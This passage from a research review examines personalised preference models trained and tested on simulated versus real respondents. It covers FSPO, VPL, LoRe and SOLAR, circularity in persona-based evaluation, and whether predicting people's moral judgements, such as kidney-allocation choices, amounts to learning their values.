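| FSPO with a written guess at the user's description | 90.3 | Not reported |
| Base model with the user's true description | 90.9 | Not applicable |

(One sentence in the paper calls the 1,500 users real, but its abstract and its account of the dataset make clear that they are synthetic.)

On this comparison, FSPO's win rate was 14 points lower with real people than with synthetic users. Human inconsistency probably explains part of this gap. GPT-4o chose for the synthetic users, and Singh and colleagues discarded its choice whenever it changed with the order of the responses.

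They had also made the synthetic users unusually decisive, by adding details to unclear personas until it was settled which response the user would prefer. This reduced the average uncertainty of the choices from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, where an even split between two options is 0.69. That is roughly the difference between picking the favoured response 66 per cent of the time and picking it 97 per cent.

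Real users are less decisive. Suppose FSPO's response really does suit people better in 82.6 per cent of cases, and they pick the better response with probability $q$. The win rate would then be

$$0.826\,q + 0.174\,(1-q)$$

This equals the observed 68.2 per cent if $q$ is about 0.78. Human inconsistency could therefore explain the whole fall, but FSPO may also work less well on real people. Asking participants some of the questions twice would help separate the two explanations.

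The human study did not include the pooled model, which is a bigger problem for a claim about personalisation. With synthetic users, pooled preference training beat the base model 72.4 per cent of the time without any information about the individual, so most of FSPO's advantage over the base model may not depend on personal data. In PRISM-X, the personal and pooled models beat the base model at almost the same rate, 59 and 58 per cent. The human study therefore shows that training on synthetic users can produce responses that real people prefer, but it does not show that personalisation is the reason.

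Singh and colleagues also trained and tested FSPO on PRISM's human judgements. It predicted held-out choices with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 61.7 per cent for a pooled method. This would be strong evidence that personal data help if the example choices and the test choices came from separate conversations. The paper doesn't say whether they did, so some test answers may have leaked into the examples.

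### Other methods scored on both kinds of data

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of modelling preferences on two synthetic datasets, P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, and one dataset of human judgements. P-SOUPS gives its simulated users opposing written preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. The simulated users in PersonalLLM are reward models or mixtures of them. The human judgements come from the five people who had compared the most summaries for Reddit TL;DR.

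A reward-model version of Li and colleagues' approach performed best on all three datasets. Retrieval, which put a user's three most relevant earlier choices in a language model's prompt, performed worst. The top and bottom of the ranking thus carried over from synthetic to real data. But the differences between methods were large on the synthetic datasets, whereas on the human data every method except retrieval performed about equally well.

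The near-tie was predictable from how much the users disagreed. The majority's choice matched each human annotator's choice 81 to 87 per cent of the time, so a personal model could add little. On P-SOUPS, whose users were designed to disagree, the match was only 51 to 59 per cent. The size of a gain on such users is therefore little help in predicting the gain on people who mostly agree, but the near-tie doesn't show that simulation misleads in general.

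Dong and colleagues tested adaptation to new users only on PersonalLLM. A method called group preference optimisation (GPO) nearly matched a separate model trained on all of a user's data, with only 30 to 300 judgements. Real people's judgements are noisier, so GPO might need many more of them.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that gives each person a weighted mix of shared reward functions. PersonalLLM generates its simulated users in the same way, so good results on them show that LoRe works when its main assumption is true. Bose and colleagues also tested LoRe on real people's judgements from Reddit TL;DR and PRISM, and report that it outperformed VPL and another personalised method, PAL, on both simulated and real data. This supports the ranking claim for LoRe, though its developers ran the comparison.

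VPL's results are less consistent. It uses a network to compress a user's earlier judgements into a short vector and predicts rewards from that vector. It did worse than pooled preference training with FSPO's synthetic users, but about as well as most other methods on the human judgements in Reddit TL;DR.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides a third result for VPL, using partly real and partly simulated data. The dataset contains real users' questions and lists of what each user wanted from the answer. For each question, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met those wishes and one that ignored them. VPL picked the answer that met the user's wishes more often than a pooled model did for questions about lifestyle (67.3 against 57.5 per cent) and society (67.0 against 60.9), but not for questions about art and entertainment (58.3 against 59.3).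 The original users did not choose between the answers, so these figures don't show how well VPL predicts people's judgements.

Kirk and colleagues also say that PLUS, which learns to write a text summary of each user, transfers well to PRISM data. The evidence on whether methods rank the same on simulated and real people is mixed. A method's rank can change from one dataset to another, even between two simulated ones, so a lead on a single simulated dataset is a poor guide to its rank with real people.

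### The circularity objection

A simulated respondent is usually a language model prompted with a short description of a person. The personal model is often built on a similar language model, which has already learned from its training data how such descriptions and answers go together. To predict the respondent's answers, the personal model then only has to infer the description. Its success may therefore not carry over to real people, whose judgements don't come from a prompt.

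A simulated user can be defined by very little information. In P-SOUPS, each one has one of two preferences on each of three dimensions, so there are eight possible users. If the answers are perfectly consistent, three well-chosen questions can identify any of them. In general, picking one of $K$ known descriptions takes about $\log_2 K$ yes-or-no answers, which is about eleven even for 1,500 personas. This formula is only a rough guide for FSPO, because its test personas were new to the model.

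The objection applies closely to FSPO's best result in simulation. The version that produced it first writes a guess at the user's description, then answers the question. Training rewards guesses that resemble the true description. Its win rate was 90.3 per cent, compared with 90.9 per cent for a model that received the true description. Singh and colleagues present this as a success, and it does support the claim that the model can recover a user's description. But real users have no complete written description against which to check the guess.

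In PRISM-X, the simulated users sometimes repeated details from their own profiles, which made recovery even easier. A method that learns from such conversations may receive part of the prompt directly.

Ma and colleagues' benchmark may have a related problem. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers and was also the best at identifying which answer the user would want, with accuracies of 72 to 76 per cent. The judging models did not see the user's profile, so Gemini's lead can't have come from having more information about the user. It may have detected patterns in its own writing, or it may have been the strongest judge. Ma and colleagues report that they checked for stylistic shortcuts and found none. They attribute the models' better-than-chance scores to an overlap between what individual users want and what most people want.

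### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the purpose of a simulated test is to recover known preferences. Dong and colleagues cite an argument that simulations can help researchers develop better algorithms even if they reproduce human preferences imperfectly.

The results support this up to a point. Retrieval did badly on both synthetic datasets and then on the human one, so the synthetic results correctly indicated that the method was weak. But GPO failed to learn the users in P-SOUPS, even with more data, yet it was the best at adapting to new users in PersonalLLM. A researcher who dropped GPO after the P-SOUPS result might have discarded a useful method.

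Singh and colleagues reply that their personas are not limited to what a language model would expect of people. When a persona didn't settle a choice, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a matching detail to the description. A persona can therefore combine preferences that a language model would not normally put together. This answers the worry about stereotypes well, but the worry about circularity less well, because the final choices still depend on how GPT-4o interprets a written description. The random combinations of preferences may also differ from those found in real people.

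More faithful simulators could make the circularity harmless. If a description and a language model together reproduced someone's judgements, recovering the description would be a way of learning to predict that person. The profiles in PRISM-X fall far short of this. Given each participant's actual profile and conversations, GPT-4o identified the participant's favourite model in only 40.1 per cent of rounds, so a personal model that perfectly reproduced GPT-4o's choices would do no better.

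Kirk and colleagues describe their own simulation as a widely used but fairly naive approach. They point to newer methods they did not test, such as HumanLM, which trains simulators to match real users' behaviour. A stronger language model alone may not be enough, since Pew Research Center's twins ran on the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 and still gave stereotyped answers.

Researchers can also test across model families by building the personal model on one company's language model and having models from several other companies play the respondents. If accuracy fell sharply whenever the two came from different families, the method would have been exploiting features of one family. FSPO partly does this, because its personal model is a Llama and GPT-4o makes its synthetic users' choices. But the personal model was also trained on GPT-4o's choices, so it could still have learned GPT-4o's habits.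 A stricter version would train on choices by one family and test on choices by another. Even then, accurate predictions could depend on habits that all language models share, such as playing a persona too consistently.

Testing on people avoids this problem, even when all of the training data are simulated. Zhao and colleagues' student model became much better at predicting strangers' real answers after training on simulated judgements. FSPO also learned only from synthetic users, and real people preferred its responses to the base model's. Recovering prompts can't fully explain either result, because the people in these tests had no prompts to recover. Learning what people in general prefer could still explain much of both results, so the test on real people also needs a pooled model trained on the same simulated judgements for comparison.

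## Does predicting someone's judgements amount to learning their values?

A personal model that predicts real people's answers well, beats a matched pooled model and comes close to the retest ceiling has not necessarily learned those people's values. Values should explain judgements in many different situations, including kinds that were not in the model's training data. Developers might claim that such a model has learned its users' values, but this is a stronger claim than that it predicts their answers.

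Psychologists often use Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) quotes his definition of values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" in a person's life. Schwartz's original theory had ten values and drew on a survey of 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. A later version has 19, including tradition, achievement, caring and humility. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values have similar motives and opposite ones tend to conflict, as openness to change does with conservation.

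By this definition, "younger patients first" is a rule for one kind of situation, not a value. It could serve several goals, such as saving as many years of life as possible or giving everyone a fair share of life. A model that had learned the goal behind the rule should also help predict what the same person thinks about vaccine priorities, and which goal she gives up when two conflict.

A measure has *construct validity* if it measures what it is meant to measure. A mathematics exam full of long word problems may partly measure reading ability and still predict next year's grades accurately. Similarly, a personal model's accuracy can be evidence that it has learned something about a person, but not necessarily her values. In PRISM-X, for instance, participants were more likely to choose longer replies, so a model could improve its predictions just by learning what length of reply each participant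 prefers.

### When youth and health go together

Suppose one respondent, Maya, thinks a kidney should always go to the younger of two patients, and another, Tom, thinks it should always go to the healthier. Both judge the same twenty pairs, and in every pair the younger patient is also the healthier one, so they give the same answers.

A simple personal model gives each person a weight for youth and a weight for health, and predicts the choice between patients A and B with the Bradley-Terry formula:

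$$P(\text{A gets the kidney}) = \sigma\big(w_{\text{youth}}\,\Delta_{\text{youth}} + w_{\text{health}}\,\Delta_{\text{health}}\big)$$

$\Delta_{\text{youth}}$ is how much younger A is than B, and $\Delta_{\text{health}}$ is how much healthier. If the two differences are equal in every training pair, with a common value $\Delta$, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{A gets the kidney}) = \sigma\big((w_{\text{youth}} + w_{\text{health}})\,\Delta\big)$$

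The training data therefore determine only the sum of the weights. If the sum is 2, the weights could be 2 and 0, which describes Maya, or 0 and 2, which describes Tom. Fitting a model with a penalty on large weights gives 1 and 1 for both of them, because those weights have the smallest sum of squares. Training or testing on more pairs of the same kind would not reveal the difference between Maya and Tom, because all of these weights give the same predictions for such pairs.

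The difference appears when the traits favour different patients. Suppose A is younger and B is healthier, so that $\Delta_{\text{youth}} = 1$ and $\Delta_{\text{health}} = -1$. The younger patient gets the kidney with a probability of 88 per cent under Maya's true weights and 12 per cent under Tom's, but the fitted model predicts 50 per cent for both people.

Such pairs may be too rare to affect the overall score much. Suppose youth and health conflict in 5 per cent of test pairs, Tom always follows his rule, and the model wrongly gives him Maya's weights. The model will be right 95 per cent of the time, but wrong on every pair that distinguishes Tom's values from Maya's. Researchers therefore need to include enough of these pairs and score them separately.

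### One criterion, several reasons

Real respondents also use one trait as a stand-in for another. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. Many of them used age as a proxy for how long a patient would probably live after the transplant. The kidney data that Dickerson and colleagues used give each patient's age but not life expectancy, so no model trained on those data alone could distinguish respondents who cared about youth from those who cared about extra years of life.

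The interviewees often gave different reasons for using the same criterion. The last column of the table adds invented cases in which those reasons would probably lead to different choices.

| Criterion | Reasons that interviewees gave | Case that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Past drinking | The patient may not look after the new kidney; the patient should answer for past conduct | A former heavy drinker who has been sober for ten years |
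| Time on the waiting list | The need is more urgent; the patient has suffered longer; those who have waited longest should go first | The patient who has waited longest but is in stable health |
| Dependents | The transplant helps more people; children might otherwise go into foster care | A patient who supports two elderly parents |

People also differed in how they used a criterion. Some counted a patient's dependents, while others only considered whether there were any. Two interviewees would rank a patient lower for age only if the patient was much older than the others. A study needs patients of several different ages to detect a threshold like that. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), an earlier study of such choices, used only two ages, and its discussion states that a real exchange would need more.

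### The same verdict with different motives

Simulated respondents can match people's moral verdicts without matching their judgements about motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never happened. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Respondents rated the doctor's moral character and four possible motives on six-point scales.

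The human ratings came from an earlier study with samples of 125 and 742 people. Wu and Dreher had five language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answer as personas with similar ages, genders and student status. The next table shows the average ratings when the doctor reported the fraud minus the average ratings when the doctor kept quiet. The human figures come from the smaller sample.

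| Rating | People | Range across the five language models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

The models broadly reproduced how people ranked the doctor's character across the four versions of the story. But when the doctor reported the fraud, every model inferred a stronger wish to help others, while people did not. People also suspected more hostility, and no model inferred as large an increase.

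People who saw more hostility in the doctor tended to judge the doctor's character slightly less favourably, and this link was weaker in four of the five models. People's verdicts might therefore change more than the models' if the story gave the doctor a grudge against the colleague, but Wu and Dreher did not test this. Their study covers one story and compares averages, so it can't show how well a model reproduces any individual's reasoning. Even so, a researcher who checked only the character ratings would have missed the difference in how people and models rated the doctor's motives.

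### Inferring values from posts and comments

Some researchers try to model values directly. Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 Americans each rate 30 posts from the social network X on how strongly each one expressed Schwartz's 19 values. People often disagreed. Everyone who rated a post about invisible disabilities agreed that it expressed concern for others but not tradition, but they were divided on whether it expressed humility.

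The researchers built a personal model of these perceptions in three steps:

1. In a pilot study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts. The researchers used these ratings to find 25 questions that captured most of the disagreement between people.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict the average rating of a post.
3. For each value, they trained a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) to predict a person's rating from GPT-4o's estimate and the person's answers to the 25 questions.

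On posts that were not in the training data, two people's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.20. The fine-tuned GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with individual raters, and the personal model's had a correlation of 0.33. Some of the gain from 0.29 to 0.33 may come from more training data rather than from information about the individual, because the random forests learned from ratings of 3,000 posts and GPT-4o from only 600. A random forest without the 25 answers would have been the right comparison.

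The model predicts which values a person *sees* in a post, which is different from the values she holds. For eight of the 19 values, Epstein and colleagues found a relationship between how strongly people held the value and how likely they were to see it in posts. They found none for the other eleven. A model could therefore do this task very well without learning whether its user cares about humility.

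Lee and Goldwasser (2025) come closer to modelling the values people hold in *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*. They studied the eight most active commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each commenter had left between 1,782 and 2,857 verdicts. Their method, SOLAR, uses a language model to identify which values conflict in a situation and which the commenter put first. To predict the commenter's verdict on a new situation, SOLAR finds the five most relevant earlier trade-offs and gives them to GPT-4o.

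The table gives macro F1, an accuracy score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the rarer and the more common verdict. A situation counts as contested if less than 70 per cent of the forum's users agreed on a verdict.

| Basis for the examples in GPT-4o's prompt | All situations | Contested situations |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's comments | 72.2 | 52.7 |
| The commenter's own comments, chosen at random | 75.0 | 55.4 |
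| The commenter's comments on similar situations, with differing verdicts | 77.4 | 57.5 |
| Schwartz's ten original values | 75.8 | 55.0 |
| SOLAR's value trade-offs | 78.1 | 60.6 |

Personal information clearly helped, but describing it as value trade-offs added only 0.6 points over a good selection of the person's comments, or 3.2 points on contested situations. A small text classifier that learned each commenter's verdicts without modelling their values scored 60.0 on the contested situations, almost as high as SOLAR's score. These scores are therefore weak evidence that SOLAR identified the commenters' values correctly.

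The pattern in the inferred values is better evidence. One commenter put respect for boundaries above social expectations 90 per cent of the time, another only 45 per cent, and similar values tended to rank high or low together. But a language model had also named and helped to group the values, so some of this consistency may come from how it interpreted the comments. Lee and Goldwasser say that the best check would be to ask the commenters, which they leave to future work. Researchers could also compare the inferred values with the commenters' answers to Schwartz's questionnaire.

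### How stable is the target?

A person's values may be hard to learn because her judgements keep changing. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs of patients appeared in every session. The larger of their two studies analysed 52 people.

People made their usual choice at least 99 per cent of the time on three pairs with an obvious answer, but 86 to 88 per cent of the time on three contested pairs. Even a model that always predicted each person's usual choice would therefore be wrong about one time in seven or eight on the contested pairs. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

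Some of this instability may be indifference, because people changed their answers more often when the two patients were nearly equal by the weights a model had estimated for each person. Someone with perfectly stable values might pick either of two patients whose claims she considers equal. Haste doesn't seem to explain the instability, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice.

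The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. The predictions matched on 79.6 per cent of pairs when the two models came from sessions with the same person, and on 73.4 per cent when they came from different people. This suggests that people's judgements are only slightly closer to their own earlier judgements than to other people's.

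This comparison probably makes people look less consistent than they are. The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the same-person models used only one session each. Boerstler and colleagues also trained models on separate sessions with a simulated respondent who always followed fixed rules, and these models agreed on only 88.6 per cent of pairs. More than half of the disagreement between same-person models could therefore come from the small amount of data in each session. The rest could come from changing values or ordinary noise.

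Four of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their minds during the interview about whether a criterion mattered. One first said that a patient's future working hours were irrelevant, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their decisions, and some said that more information about the patients might change their answers. People may form some of their preferences while they answer, in which case a model has no settled value to learn for those preferences.

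*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes asking the same people repeatedly to separate deeply held views from passing ones. This would average out noise, but it would not show whether a person's answers depend on youth or health, because even perfectly consistent answers can have reasons that the items don't distinguish.

### Is prediction enough?

For many purposes, a model only needs to predict what a person will choose. An assistant that drafts replies in the style its user usually picks does its job whether the user likes brevity or is short of time. Expecting a model to learn why people choose as they do may be unrealistic, because people have limited knowledge of their own reasons. Most of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees said they weighed the criteria against one another, but they could say only which mattered more, not by how much.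 A researcher therefore has no complete record of a person's reasons to compare with the model's.

Keswani and colleagues argue that in moral decisions, matching how a person reaches a decision can matter even more than matching the verdict. One of their interviewees worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and might rank priorities differently. If a hospital used a model to represent her views, she might want to know whether it ranked drinkers lower to punish them or to protect the transplant. She can't learn that from accurate predictions, and without knowing it she can't correct the model.

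Reasons also matter for prediction when a case is unlike the training data. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 short moral scenarios to alter its meaning. For example, a campaign to release "wrongfully convicted" prisoners became one to release "rightfully convicted" prisoners. On a scale from −4 to 4, the average human rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's rating fell only from 3.86 to 3.81.

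Across all 30 scenarios, the rewording shifted human ratings by an average of 2.20 points. It shifted GPT-4o-mini's ratings by 0.42 points and those of Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human answers from psychology experiments, by 1.25. The four models' ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.97 or more on the original scenarios, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. Newer models may detect such changes more reliably, but the near-perfect correlations on familiar scenarios did not reveal the problem.

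Much of the disagreement is therefore about how wide a range of judgements a model has to predict correctly. If it could predict Tom's choices between young and healthy patients, his view of the sober former drinker and his opinions on vaccine priorities, it would have learned most of what "his values" usually means. Anyone who has to justify or challenge a decision would still need the reasons in a form they can check.

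### What could a simulated respondent's values be?

For some simulated respondents, learning their values has an exact meaning. A user in PersonalLLM is a set of ten weights on reward models, so learning that user's "values" means recovering the weights. When a language model plays a persona, its answers come from the description in the prompt, the model's general habits and chance.

If a simulated respondent is described as putting health before age, that preference may guide its answers to many different questions, somewhat as a value would. But where the description contains nothing relevant, the answers depend on the language model's habits, which all respondents run on that model share. Wu and Dreher found that their personas' details made little difference. An age gap of nearly 16 years changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points on the six-point scale. A personal model trained on such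 respondents would mostly learn how one language model judges whistleblowers.

Two real people who fit the same description can still differ consistently, as Maya and Tom do, but two simulated respondents with the same prompt and language model differ only by chance. A personal model therefore has nothing individual to learn about either simulated respondent. The exception is a simulation that adds earlier answers to the prompt, as Pew Research Center's did, because a randomly drawn answer can then influence later ones and create a lasting difference between the two respondents.

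The language model's own habits might count as values if they guided its answers across situations. The evidence is against this for the older models that Schröder and colleagues tested, whose ratings often followed a scenario's wording more closely than its meaning. Stronger models may behave more consistently. But any such values would still be the language model's own, even if it answered as a thousand different personas.

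Simulated respondents are useful because a researcher can change their stated goal without changing anything else. The researcher could tell one copy to put youth first and another to put health first, train a personal model on each copy's judgements, and test both models on pairs that separate the two traits. This would show whether the training items contain enough information to distinguish the goals, and whether the method can use it, before anyone recruits real respondents.
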